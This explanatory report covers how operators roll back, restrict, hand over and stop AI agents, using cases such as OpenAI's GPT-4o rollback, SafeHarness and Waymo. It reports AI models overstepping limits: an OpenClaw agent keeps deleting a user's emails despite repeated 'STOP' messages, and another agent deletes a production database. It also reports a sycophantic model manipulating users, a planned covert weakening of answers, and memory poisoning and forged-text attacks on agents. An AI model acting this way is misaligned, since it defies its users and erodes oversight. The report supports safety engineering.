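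Before repairing a module's output, an operator has to find it. This requires provenance, a record of which version wrote each entry and which earlier entries it used. With the registry's history, the operator can establish when the faulty version was live, list what it wrote, and follow the links to summaries and skills built from those entries. All of this can then be deleted or rebuilt from the original invoices. Ding and colleagues warn that summarising can discard the links even when the summary scores well in memory tests. Without the links, the company has to restore a snapshot or have staff check everything from the period. Neither reverses a transfer that the cash-management agent has made based on the spreadsheet.

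Poor records can also lead an operator to roll back the wrong component. Chen and colleagues cite a study in which poisoned shared memory looked like a fault in the model. Reinstalling an earlier model would have left the poisoned memory in place. Chen and colleagues recommend recording which model, add-ons, policy prompt and safety classifier were active, since a model's faulty behaviour may otherwise be mistaken for an ordinary limitation.

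### OpenAI's withdrawal of a GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model in its chatbot ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the rollout began on 24 April and finished the next day. By 27 April the company had seen that the updated model was too eager to please. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

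Late on Sunday night, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model with every conversation, to reduce the effect. On Monday it began returning all traffic to the previous version, which took around 24 hours because it wanted to keep the service stable and avoid new problems. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reports that free users got the old version back first and that paying users were due to follow later on 29 April. OpenAI had taken about three days to recognise the fault, longer than it took to reverse it.

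OpenAI released the update because evaluations generally looked good and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but the release process had no specific test for sycophancy. An automatic rollback trigger based on the same measurements would probably have missed the problem too. One of the changes in the update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training signals, and such ratings can favour agreeable answers.

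The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial separately. In its early assessment, OpenAI said they may have caused the problem in combination. Restoring the entire previous model removed all of them, so the company did not first have to identify which change was responsible. The rollback could not undo the effects of advice that users had already followed.

### How a rollback increased Knight Capital's losses

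Knight Capital, a US stockbroker, made a faulty upgrade worse by trying to reverse it. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) described the events in its order against the firm, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight's order router filled each customer's order by sending smaller orders to the market. The router's servers still contained Power Peg, a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg relied on a counter to stop sending orders once the customer's order was filled. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program without checking whether Power Peg still worked.

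In July 2012 Knight installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme. The code was supposed to replace an older function called Power Peg, and it reused the flag that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the installation. When the programme started on 1 August, the seven updated servers handled the flagged orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag activated Power Peg, which no longer had the counter that would have stopped it, so it kept sending orders to the market.

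While trading continued, Knight uninstalled the new code from the seven servers where it was working. This brought back the old code, and because flagged orders were still arriving, Power Peg started on those servers too. The SEC said this "worsened the problem". Within about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders had led to some 4 million trades, and Knight ultimately lost more than $460 million. The SEC's order gives no separate figure for the loss the rollback added. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

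Power Peg had been harmless for years because nothing activated it. The rollback restored the old code while the flag kept its new meaning, so Power Peg received orders that were never meant for it. Clearing the flag at the same time would presumably have kept Power Peg inactive. Knight also had evidence that the old version was the faulty one, since the eighth server was already running it. Before the market opened, an internal system had sent staff 97 emails with the error "Power Peg disabled", but the SEC found that staff generally did not review such messages. Unlike OpenAI, which returned to a model that had served the same users only days earlier, Knight returned to code it had not used for nine years.

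### When the earlier model is no longer available

OpenAI could restore the previous GPT-4o because it still had the model and controlled the servers. A company that uses a model through a provider's API has only the model's name in its registry. If the provider stops serving the model, the company can still change the binding back, but every call will fail. OpenAI later retired GPT-4o itself from ChatGPT, in February 2026, so people who had built their ChatGPT work around it could no longer return to it there.

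A model can also change while its name stays the same. ChatGPT users saw the name GPT-4o before the April 2025 update, while it was live, and after the rollback. An agent that selects its model by such a name may switch versions without any change in the company's registry. If the provider offers fixed, dated versions, the company should use one and record when the provider plans to retire it.

The date on which a provider retires a model also limits how long a company can roll back to it. If the company moves its invoice agent to a new model in January and the provider retires the old one in February, the company can't fix a fault discovered in March by rolling back. It should therefore test another replacement while the old model still runs, so that it can give both the same invoices and compare the results. Alternatively, it can use an open-weight model, which it can store and run itself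 for as long as it needs. The company would then need suitable hardware and might have to accept a weaker model.

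## Falling back to a safer mode

A company with no earlier version of its agent to return to can still withdraw some of the agent's permissions, pass control to a simpler program, send the request to another model or ask a person to decide.

### Withdrawing permissions

*SafeHarness* sorts an agent's tools into five tiers by risk and withdraws them one tier at a time. Before each call, software outside the model compares the tool's tier with the highest tier currently allowed. The table applies the five tiers to the invoice agent, assuming that payments and emails count as network tools and that the ledger is on the company's own system.

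| Level | Tools withdrawn at this level | What the invoice agent can no longer do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | – |
| 1 | Destructive tools | Delete files or records |
| 2 | Network tools | Pay invoices and send emails |
| 3 | Tools that execute code | Run a script to add up figures |
| 4 | Tools that write | Make ledger entries |

When *SafeHarness* restores a checkpoint after a confirmed attack, it also raises the level by one. If a call looks unsafe but the evidence does not indicate an attack, it raises the level without restoring a checkpoint. It lowers the level by one after a set number of consecutive safe actions (five in the paper's example), so an agent at level 4 would need 20 safe actions to regain all its tools.

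This rule prevents one false alarm from restricting the agent permanently, but it treats harmless behaviour as evidence that the danger has passed. At level 4, the agent may complete five safe actions just by reading five invoices. If the system did not restore an earlier state, the text that led to the unsafe call may still be in the conversation when the agent gets its tools back.

The tiers also don't reflect how much damage a low-risk tool can do later. At level 2, the agent cannot pay anyone, but it can still change a supplier's account number in a file, so the money goes to the wrong account once payments resume. Restricting the agent can also leave work half finished, for instance if it drops to level 4 after making a payment but before recording it in the ledger.

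In Khan and colleagues' framework, AGENTSAFE, an agent returns to normal operation only after an investigation. The operator quarantines any tool, data source or output connected with the incident, and the agent keeps to cautious defaults, such as read-only operation, until validation is complete. An investigation is a better test than five uneventful steps, although the agent may have to wait days for an investigator. Khan and colleagues propose 50 to 100 test scenarios for the framework but report no results from them.

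### A simpler controller

Engineers who build aircraft and robots often fall back to a second controller. The computer scientist Lui Sha described one such design, the Simplex architecture, in a 2001 article. It combines a complex controller that performs well but is too complicated to verify with a simple one that engineers can verify. A decision module chooses between them many times a second:

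1. Measure the system's current state, x, such as its position and speed.
2. Take the command u that the complex controller proposes.
3. Predict every state that the command could lead to by the next cycle, allowing for disturbances such as wind.
4. If the simple controller could still keep the system safe from all of those states, carry out the command.
5. Otherwise, give control to the simple controller.

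The states from which the simple controller can keep the system safe form the recovery region, R. If f(x, u, w) is the next state under disturbance w, the command is acceptable when

f(x, u, w) ∈ R, for every disturbance w that the engineers allow for

For many systems, engineers can calculate a recovery region in advance and describe it with a single inequality, so the check is fast enough to run every cycle.

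The decision module only has to check that the simple controller could still keep the system safe after the complex controller acts. It does not have to judge whether the complex controller is right, so Simplex suits neural networks, whose reasoning nobody can verify in full. For example, a network may fly a drone between trees at any speed from which a plain braking controller could still stop the drone before it hits one. In 2020 Dung Phan and colleagues published the Neural Simplex Architecture, which adds rules for handing control back to the network and retrains the network after it proposes an unsafe command.

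The guarantee holds only while the physical model and the measurements are accurate. A gust stronger than the engineers allowed for can carry the drone out of the recovery region in one cycle.

The invoice agent has no equations of motion, so nobody can calculate its recovery region. The company can still fall back to a short program that pays an invoice only if it matches a purchase order and the account number on file, and passes everything else to a clerk. This program is much easier to check than a language model, but having it doesn't prove that the company could recover from whatever the agent did before the switch.

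### A less capable model

Anthropic switches models to limit misuse. It released Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 to the public with classifiers, which are automated checks for requests in a few risky fields. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that a flagged request about offensive cybersecurity may go to the older model Opus 4.8, and one about biology or chemistry to Opus 5. The application blocks the original request, reruns it on the other model in the same conversation, tells the user and labels the answer. The conversation then stays on the less capable model until the user switches back.

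Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* describes a similar arrangement for Opus 5 and 5.5, except that Anthropic blocks attempts to extract the model's internal reasoning instead of passing them to another model. The fallback model has its own safeguards and may also refuse the request. If a user has turned off automatic switching, a flagged request pauses the conversation.

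Anthropic first planned to weaken Fable 5's answers to requests about developing frontier language models without notifying the user. The programmer Simon Willison quotes the system card, Anthropic's safety report on the model, as saying that Fable 5 would "limit effectiveness" on such requests. After an outcry in June 2026, Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that they would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8. An agent's operator needs to be told, because otherwise a deliberately weakened answer looks like an ordinary mistake.

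The classifiers check everything an agent's model reads, including files, memory and search results. If the invoice agent ran on Fable 5, an invoice for laboratory toxins might move it to Opus 5 even though nobody had asked about biology. A forger could add such text so that a weaker model handles the invoice. The company should therefore test the agent on every model it might fall back to.

Automatic switching is also off by default for software that uses Anthropic's API. Until a developer sets it up, a blocked request returns a reason for stopping and status code 200, which normally means success. An agent whose code checks only the status code could treat a refusal as a finished answer.

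### Handing over to a person

To hand over a decision, the agent stops at a point where it can wait, sends its question with the relevant information, and continues once someone answers. In Khan and colleagues' version, a reviewer sees the proposed action, the reasons for it and its likely effects, then approves, changes or rejects it. The system records each decision, so the operator can see how often reviewers overrule the agent. If they almost never do, the agent may be reliable, or the reviewers may be approving everything without reading it.

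When a system falls back to a person, that person might only give advice. Waymo's robotaxis contact a remote team when they are unsure how to proceed, but according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), the remote operator does not take control of the vehicle.

A reviewer can check an agent's work independently only if they see information that didn't come from the agent. If the invoice agent has misread 1250,00 euros as 125,000, a clerk who sees only its summary will approve the wrong amount. The screen should show the original invoice next to the draft.

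### What starts a fallback

A trigger consists of a measurement and a threshold. *SafeHarness* first uses fixed rules to give each tool call a risk score between 0 and 1, such as 0.95 for deleting a database. It allows calls below a lower threshold and blocks those at or above an upper one. A separate language model, the judge, classifies the calls in between as safe, uncertain or unsafe. For uncertain calls, *SafeHarness* uses a further prompt to assess whether the user's request or an attacker's text probably caused the call.

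In the published algorithm, only the judge's verdicts raise the restriction level. A call that the rules block outright leaves the agent's other permissions unchanged. It does count towards a second measurement, the share of violations among the last 20 actions:

v̂ = (violations among the last 20 actions) / 20

If v̂ exceeds 0.3, which takes seven violations, the judge has to examine every later action. This catches a burst of suspicious behaviour but not a single disastrous payment, which would raise v̂ only to 0.05. The rules and the judge have to stop such a payment without this fallback.

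A monitor misses failures that do not affect what it measures. The misread invoice involves no forbidden tool and no attacker, so it might pass all these checks. A more sensitive monitor catches more failures but also produces more false alarms, which soon outnumber the real ones if failures are rare.

Suppose 10 of a company's 10,000 invoices are forged. A sensitive monitor flags nine of the forgeries and 2% of the genuine invoices, so a clerk has to check about 209 invoices. A less sensitive monitor flags six forgeries and 0.2% of the genuine invoices, so the clerk has to check only about 26. If each check costs 5 euros and each missed forgery costs 10,000, the total cost is about 11,000 euros with the sensitive monitor and 40,000 with the other. The sensitive monitor is the better choice here, provided the clerk keeps reading carefully after many false alarms.

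Anthropic makes a similar choice for Fable 5 and calls its safeguards "intentionally broad". It publishes no false-alarm rates, but its billing rules show that false alarms are less frequent for biology, extraction attempts and frontier model development than for other categories.

### How well SafeHarness worked

*SafeHarness* tests agents on 200 tasks from Agent-SafetyBench, a collection of risky assignments. Each task was run once without an attack and under five kinds of attack. All agents used DeepSeek-V3.2, with and without extended reasoning. The paper compares several protections, including a simple safety policy in the prompt. The table gives the share of runs with unsafe behaviour, excluding runs in which the agent never reached a risky decision. It also gives the share of attacked runs that the agent completed safely.

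| Agent | Unsafe: no protection | Unsafe: safety prompt | Unsafe: *SafeHarness* | Completed safely: safety prompt | Completed safely: *SafeHarness* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 51.2% | 40.7% | 28.7% | 55.7% | 67.5% |
| Agent with a critic | 45.0% | 31.9% | 26.3% | 62.3% | 59.4% |
| Agent with a skill memory | 62.0% | 54.2% | 39.2% | 41.9% | 56.5% |
| Single agent, reasoning | 57.3% | 43.1% | 34.6% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
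| Agent with a critic, reasoning | 48.2% | 39.3% | 33.8% | 55.2% | 54.4% |
| Agent with a skill memory, reasoning | 61.8% | 49.5% | 38.1% | 47.7% | 57.5% |

*SafeHarness* had the lowest rate of unsafe behaviour in all six set-ups, cutting it by 38% on average compared with no protection, but more than a quarter of its runs were still unsafe. The paper's text also overstates one result. It gives a reduction of about 23 percentage points for every reasoning agent, but the table shows 14.5 for the one with a critic.

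Agents with a critic produced slightly more safe completions with the safety prompt than with *SafeHarness*. Without extended reasoning, *SafeHarness* also lowered the share of tasks that got a meaningful response from 86.5% to 77.9%. The researchers attribute this drop to *SafeHarness* blocking unsafe completions. But the safety prompt raised the share to 91.8%, so *SafeHarness* probably blocked some harmless work too.

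These figures measure the whole architecture, including input filters and tool checks, so they don't show how much the restriction levels contributed. The single agent could take at most five steps per task. If every task started at level 0 and the agent needed five safe actions to regain a tier, no run was long enough to test the restoration rule.

The grading may also favour *SafeHarness*. GPT-4o-mini judged suspicious calls during the runs and then graded the results, so it could miss the same unsafe action both times. The runs also used simulated tools.

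### Switching in time

Even an accurate trigger is useless if the fallback starts too late. For a moving robot that falls back to braking, the distance it needs is

d = v(t_detect + t_switch) + v²/(2a)

Here v is the robot's speed, t_detect the time the monitor takes to notice the danger, t_switch the time until the brakes engage, and a the deceleration. The first term is the distance the robot covers before it starts to brake, and the second is the braking distance.

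At 2 m/s, with delays of 0.3 and 0.1 seconds and a deceleration of 2 m/s², the robot needs 0.8 + 1.0 = 1.8 metres to stop. If 2 metres are free, it stops in time. An extra 0.4 seconds of delay, perhaps from a slower vision module, raises the distance to 2.6 metres, and the robot hits the obstacle even though the brakes and the monitor work as before. With the longer delay, the robot would have to slow to about 1.6 m/s to stop within 2 metres.

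The formula assumes a stationary obstacle and constant deceleration, so a wet floor or a person walking towards the robot requires more room.

A software agent can often avoid this race by waiting for the check to finish before it acts. *SafeHarness* verifies a tool call before carrying it out, so a slow check delays the call but doesn't let it run unverified.

### When the backup fails for the same reason

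Two components protect each other only if they rarely fail together. Suppose each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing during a task. If the failures are independent, both components fail in one task in a million. If a tenth of each component's failures come from a cause that makes both fail, both fail in about one task in 10,000, a hundred times as often.

The European rocket Ariane 5 first flew on 4 June 1996, with a backup unit that had the same fault as the main one. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) describes two inertial reference systems, which measured the rocket's movements and had identical hardware and software. One was active and the other was on standby, and the on-board computer was to switch to the standby unit if the active one failed.

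About 37 seconds into the flight, the software in both units tried to convert a number related to horizontal velocity into a 16-bit format, but the number exceeded the format's maximum of 32,767. Both units then shut down their processors, as their specification required. The standby unit failed one 72-millisecond data cycle before the active one, so the computer had nothing to switch to. It read the active unit's diagnostic output as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to their limits. The rocket veered, began to break up and destroyed itself.

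The software came almost unchanged from Ariane 4, which had a much lower horizontal velocity early in flight. The faulty calculation served no purpose after lift-off. Engineers had kept it running into the flight so that an Ariane 4 countdown could resume quickly after a late hold, and Ariane 5 did not need this feature.

The Board traced the shutdown rule to a habit of planning only for random hardware failures. Switching off a component and using an identical spare makes sense if the component breaks by chance, but identical software given the same input makes the same error. The project had simulated equipment failures and recovery using software models instead of the two real units. According to the Board, a ground test that fed simulated Ariane 5 flight data to a real unit would have exposed the fault.

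In agent systems too, a model and its fallback can fail from the same cause. When Anthropic's application reruns a request on another model in the same conversation, the second model also receives any false information in that conversation. Two models from one provider may also become unavailable in the same outage. For the invoice agent, a second model that reads the original invoice is a better backup than one that reads the first model's notes.

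### When every vehicle asks at once

On 20 December 2025, a power cut turned off traffic lights across almost a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from a remote operator before proceeding, and wait until someone responds.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), published three days later, said the cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in requests for confirmation had created a backlog, and that delayed answers had "in some cases" added to congestion. The company had introduced the confirmations early in its deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages.

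Waymo (2026) gave more detail in a later filing to the California Public Utilities Commission. Some signals were dark from noon, and requests rose far above normal at about 5 pm. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its vehicles operated in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which a car needed outside help to proceed, under the regulator's definition. Waymo says some of these stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion, but does not say how many occurred at dark signals. In more than 96% of cases, the car eventually drove on by itself.

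San Francisco's transportation authority, SFCTA, reports at least 63 manual retrievals, which is consistent with Waymo's figure of just under 4% of the stops. SFCTA also says that more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but only 829 were in the area, so it probably counted stops as vehicles.

Waymo told the regulator that it could not speculate about first responders' experience and mentioned only two cars that responders had moved by hand. According to SFCTA, at least three cars directly hindered emergency services. One ambulance lost 40 minutes, and cars blocked firefighters on the way to two fires, including the one that had caused the power cut. San Francisco also told the regulator about three events that affected the fire department, but cautioned that city records are incomplete. Waymo's first account is therefore broadly accurate about the cause but incomplete about the consequences.

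The emergency hotline became a second bottleneck. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that city dispatchers called it 31 times and that emergency staff once spent 53 minutes on hold.

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that this did not look like a software failure in the cars but an "operational management failure". The remote team had enough capacity for cars that became unsure one at a time. A power cut makes hundreds unsure at once. The number of operators needed at any moment is roughly

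operators = requests per hour × hours per request

Suppose each car in a fleet of 800 needs an operator's help once every two hours, and each request takes 30 seconds to answer. Three or four operators would then be busy on average. If each car needed help every five minutes, that average would rise to 80. Waymo has not disclosed its actual ratio of operators to cars, and its representatives declined to provide it at a city hearing in March 2026.

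Waiting was also the wrong fallback in some places. A car can pause harmlessly for ten seconds at a quiet junction, but if it waits several minutes in a busy intersection, it can block an ambulance. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society notes that some robotaxis blocked others, so operators may have needed to free them in a certain order. That is difficult if the system treats each car's request separately.

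Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in such requests and a way to mark a whole region as blacked out. Marking the region deals with the cause more directly than adding operators would, because one decision replaces many separate confirmations. The invoice agent needs something similar. If a large supplier's new invoice format sends 300 drafts to one clerk, the clerk should be able to settle the question they have in common once for all of them.

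### The case against fallback

Amazon's *Avoiding fallback in distributed systems* argues that a rarely used fallback often makes a failure worse. Around 2001, Amazon's website began to show delivery times for each product. The database that held these times could not handle the website's traffic, so the web servers read them from local caches. If a cache failed, its server queried the database directly.

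The fallback worked for months. Then all the caches failed at around the same time, and every server queried the database, which locked up. The entire website went down, and Amazon's warehouses stopped work worldwide because they depended on the same database. Without the fallback, customers would only have been unable to see delivery times.

Amazon gives several reasons why this pattern is common. Fallback code runs mainly when other things have already gone wrong. Those conditions are hard to reproduce in a test, so mistakes in the code can stay hidden for years, until the engineers who wrote it have forgotten how it works. The fallback is also usually worse in some respect than the normal method, or the company would always use it. Amazon therefore prefers to make the normal method more reliable, to deliver data before a service needs it, or to return an error and let the caller try again.

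Returning an error only works if the caller can wait. Most invoices can be paid tomorrow, so for the invoice agent, pausing may be better than maintaining a complicated fallback. A robotaxi in an intersection needs to do more than return an error, and a rocket in flight cannot try again later. Ariane's reference units reported their failure and stopped, and nothing else could do their job. ESA's *The Inquiry Board's Recommendations* therefore recommends that no sensor be allowed to stop sending "best-effort data".

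Amazon accepts that some systems need a fallback and advises using it as often as possible in normal operation. It prefers what it calls failover, which means running both methods all the time and treating them as equals. The invoice company could send one invoice in twenty through drafts-only mode every week. This would take some clerk time, but it would keep the clerks in practice and reveal a broken approval screen before the company depends on it.

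A fallback that works in regular use at low volume may still fail in a crisis. Waymo's cars already used remote confirmation in normal service and in smaller outages, and Amazon's servers could query the database safely as long as only a few did so. The invoice company should therefore also send a whole day's invoices through drafts-only mode at least once and count how many are still waiting that evening.

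## Stopping an agent safely

When no reduced mode is safe enough, the operator has to stop the agent altogether. The invoice agent's halt command ends its process but does not stop work the agent has started elsewhere.

### Why ending the process is not enough

Suppose a clerk halts the invoice agent at 14:00 on a Wednesday because it has started paying invoices twice. The table shows what might be in progress at that moment.

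| Under way at 14:00 | What happens after the process ends |
|---|---|
| A payment request has gone to the bank, which has not replied | The bank may make the payment, and the agent will not receive the reply |
| A payment has gone through but is not in the ledger | The books show a paid invoice as unpaid |
| A transfer is scheduled for Friday | The bank makes it on Friday |
| A sub-agent is working on another server | It continues, and can still pay suppliers if it has a login |
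| An approval request is in a manager's inbox | The manager may approve a payment that a restarted agent then makes |

The process may also start again, because many servers automatically restart a program that ends unexpectedly. The agent could then resume from its last checkpoint. Desktop agents can have a similar problem. Closing Cowork, Anthropic's general-purpose desktop agent, only postpones a scheduled task. If the application is closed when a task is due, Cowork skips the task and runs it automatically once the user reopens the application, according to Anthropic's description, which Willison quoted in February 2026.

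### From request to confirmation

A complete halt begins by blocking new actions. The runtime carries out the model's tool calls, so it can reject every call that arrives after the stop request, even if the model keeps making them. It also has to clear any waiting tasks, or the agent may begin the next one. In OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own computers and instruct through chat apps, the /stop command ends the current run and clears the messages queued for that session, according to OpenClaw's *fix(auto-reply): expand standalone stop phrases*.

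The runtime then deals with actions already in progress. It can cancel a calculation, but it cannot recall a payment request that has been sent. GoClaw's *Panic Stop*, the documentation of a smaller agent project, lists sent requests among the limitations of its emergency stop. The runtime therefore has to wait for the bank's reply or ask the bank whether the payment went through. If it did, the payment still needs a ledger entry, so the block must allow a few closing actions that the company has approved in advance. A short, fixed program should carry them out, because the agent would still be running if the model chose them.

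To stop sub-agents and scheduled jobs, the runtime needs a list of them, which it can build by recording each one when the agent creates it. OpenClaw's /stop command ends the sub-agents started from the session and reports how many it stopped. Background programs must be stopped separately. OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run* advises users to ask the agent to end them, which may not work if they are stopping the agent because it ignores instructions. Friday's transfer won't appear in any list of running programs, so the company has to cancel it at the bank.

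A sub-agent may also lose its connection to the controller, which sends the halt command, while it can still reach the bank. A lease protects against this by letting the sub-agent run only for a fixed period, such as 60 seconds, unless the controller renews it. If no renewal arrives, the sub-agent's own runtime stops it when the period ends. However, a short network fault that blocks renewal will also stop sub-agents that are working properly.

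Revoking credentials limits what any forgotten sub-agent can do. Tallam proposes giving every permission an expiry time and restricting each agent to permissions held by all the agents above it in the chain of delegation. Withdrawing the invoice agent's right to pay should then remove that right from its sub-agents too. But some services check only a token's signature and expiry date, so they accept a revoked token until it expires. Tokens that last ten minutes rather than a month greatly shorten this gap. Revocation also won't stop Friday's transfer, because the bank accepted it while the login was valid.

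In an orderly halt, the company revokes the agent's credentials after the closing actions, because the agent needs them to write the ledger entry. If an attacker controls the agent, the company should revoke the credentials immediately and have a clerk make the entry by hand.

The invoice agent has reached a safe state when the company could leave everything unattended over a long weekend without harm. In that state, the bank has confirmed or rejected every payment, the ledger matches the bank's records, no transfers are scheduled, and the manager can no longer approve the old request.

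Someone then has to check with the bank and on the servers that everything has stopped, because the agent may not know what is still running. A clerk compares the bank's list of completed and scheduled transfers with the ledger, while an engineer looks for remaining processes and checks that the old login no longer works. Seeing no activity for five minutes is weak evidence if a job runs every hour, so the engineer should also inspect the schedules. They also need to know how many sub-agents there were, because a report that three have stopped doesn't show that all of them have.

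### Immediate and controlled stops

Industrial machines involve a similar choice between a quick stop and a controlled one. IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories, which a manual from the motor manufacturer JVL summarises. A category 0 stop cuts power to the moving parts immediately. A category 1 stop uses power to bring the machine to rest and then cuts the power. A category 2 stop also brings the machine to rest but leaves the power on.

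The fastest way to stop a robot arm can make its movement less predictable. In a category 0 stop, each joint brakes as hard as it can, so the arm may leave its programmed path, according to Universal Robots' *Glossary*. In a category 1 stop, the arm stays on the path. The standard that defines these categories does not cover software agents, but the categories apply fairly well to such agents.

| Category | Equivalent for the invoice agent | Main risk |
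|---|---|---|
| 0 | End every process and revoke every login at once | A payment remains unrecorded |
| 1 | Block new work, complete the closing actions, then revoke the logins | Harm continues during the closing actions |
| 2 | Pause the agent and leave its logins valid | A fault or a stray message starts it again |

An emergency stop must belong to category 0 or 1, and JVL adds that it must override all other functions in every operating mode. Pausing an agent that still has a bank login does not meet these requirements, and neither does a stop command that waits in a queue behind other messages.

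If the invoice agent is only mishandling a new invoice format, a controlled stop is better because it leaves the accounts consistent. If it is deleting data, the company needs an immediate stop. The agent at PocketOS deleted the production database in nine seconds, so a thirty-second controlled stop would have been too slow. The company can combine the two by setting a time limit for the controlled stop and cutting off all the agent's access when it expires. A clerk would then have to resolve any payment whose outcome was still unknown.

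Most machines can do little further harm without power, although a raised load may fall. Removing an agent's credentials may not prevent further harm, because the agent may already have left instructions with other organisations, which will still carry them out.

### When the stopping routine causes harm

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) uses investigation reports that Cruise had commissioned to reconstruct what happened next.

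Cruise's car hit the woman at 18.6 mph (30 km/h), ran over her and stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact. About a twentieth of a second later, it began to pull over. She was trapped underneath, and it dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 mph (12 km/h).

The car was following its post-collision safety procedure. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), a collision detection subsystem determined whether the car should pull over or stay where it was, based on the type of collision. The subsystem misclassified this collision as a side impact and triggered the command to pull over. The commissioned investigation identified no hardware or software failure. The procedure worked as designed but relied on the misclassification.

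Remote staff could not have prevented the movement, because the car was already pulling over when they connected, within five seconds of the impact. A side camera showed the woman's feet and lower legs throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and did not identify them. The car slowed down because its software detected a slipping wheel, and it came to a final stop 8.8 seconds after the impact. If it had not reacted to the slip, it might have continued for up to 100 feet (30 metres).

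Engineers call the intended end of such a manoeuvre a "minimal risk condition". Koopman points out that the term means only a stable stopped condition, which may not be the least risky one available. He argues that the Cruise car should have waited for remote staff before moving again, and suggests that earlier criticism of the company's cars for blocking traffic may have influenced the design. That criticism had some basis, since stationary cars can also do harm, as Waymo's did during the 2025 power cut. No single stopping rule is safe in every situation, and a car that has just hit something may be unable to tell which situation it is in.

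Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles and said an update would have kept the car stationary. It estimated that the fault could cause another collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. A fault that rare is very unlikely to appear in ordinary test driving.

An invoice agent's closing actions can go wrong for the same reason. Suppose its halt routine requests a refund for every payment that is missing from the ledger. If only the connection to the ledger has failed, all payments will appear to be missing, and the routine will try to reverse a whole day's valid payments. Closing actions should therefore be few. If the routine cannot determine what happened, it should leave the payments alone and ask a person.

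### The stop button in the EU AI Act

Article 14(4)(e) of the European Union's AI Act requires that the people overseeing a high-risk AI system be able to intervene in its operation or interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that allows the system "to come to a halt in a safe state". A button that ends the invoice agent's process between the payment and the ledger entry would interrupt the agent but not bring it to a halt in a safe state.

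The Act does not define a safe state or set a maximum time for reaching one. It requires such measures only "as appropriate and proportionate", which leaves much to the developer's judgement and to technical standards.

The requirement does not apply yet. It was due to take effect for many systems on 2 August 2026, but The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law has postponed the high-risk duties. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used in listed fields, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that already fall under EU safety rules, such as medical devices. An agent that only pays suppliers probably belongs to neither group.

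### How often people interrupt agents

A stop button is useful only if someone notices the problem in time to press it. The possible damage is easy to estimate:

actions before the halt = actions per minute × (minutes to notice + minutes to stop)

If the invoice agent makes three payments a minute, a clerk who checks it every ten minutes and needs one minute to stop it may find 33 wrong payments.

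Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) shows how users supervise Claude Code, its coding agent. By default, the agent asks for approval before each action, but users can turn on automatic approval for all actions. Users with fewer than 50 sessions did so in about 20% of sessions, and users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is stopped.

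Anthropic concludes that experienced users approve fewer individual actions but watch the agent and step in when necessary. This is plausible, but the data don't establish that they intervene in time, because Anthropic counted interruptions and not the mistakes users missed. It also counted interruptions per turn. If experienced users set longer tasks, each turn contains more actions, and interruptions per action may not have risen.

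Many interruptions have little to do with preventing harm. In 32% of the sampled cases, users supplied missing technical information or corrections, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In another 7%, users had enough help to continue on their own. An interruption rate is therefore weak evidence of how well people would respond to an emergency.

Supervision also seems to decrease as tasks become more complex. On Anthropic's API, 87% of actions on the simplest tasks involved a person in some way, compared with 67% on the most complex. These figures are upper limits, because Claude classified the actions and sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none. The study covers late 2025 and early 2026, and nearly half the API actions were for software engineering, where a user can often test the result before anyone depends on it, which isn't possible with a supplier's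 bank account.

Asking for approval before every action would stop a wrong payment if the clerk read each request. But Willison warns of "confirmation fatigue" and doubts that people who must click "OK" every few steps will keep the agent safe. Anthropic, which sells agents and would benefit from fewer restrictions, also advises against laws that require approval for every action. The invoice company could ask for approval only for payments above a certain amount or to a new account, so that the clerk gets few enough requests to read each one.

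Agents can also stop themselves. On complex tasks, Claude Code paused to ask questions more often than users interrupted it, most commonly to offer a choice between approaches (35% of cases). Pausing to ask helps when the agent recognises that it is uncertain, but not when it confidently misreads an amount or no longer has the instruction to ask.

### The OpenClaw inbox deletion

In February 2026 Summer Yue, who works on AI safety and alignment at Meta, reported that an OpenClaw agent had deleted emails from her inbox against her instructions. Willison reproduces her explanation and describes her screenshot. She had asked the agent to suggest emails to archive or delete, and to do nothing until she told it to. This had worked on a small test inbox, but her real one was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the harness replaces older parts of a long conversation with a summary because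 the model can read only a limited amount of text at once. Yue said this removed her instruction.

The screenshot shows her asking at 6:00 pm what the agent was doing. Over the next three minutes she wrote "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW", while the agent kept issuing deletion commands. She could not stop it from her phone, so she ran to the computer it was running on.

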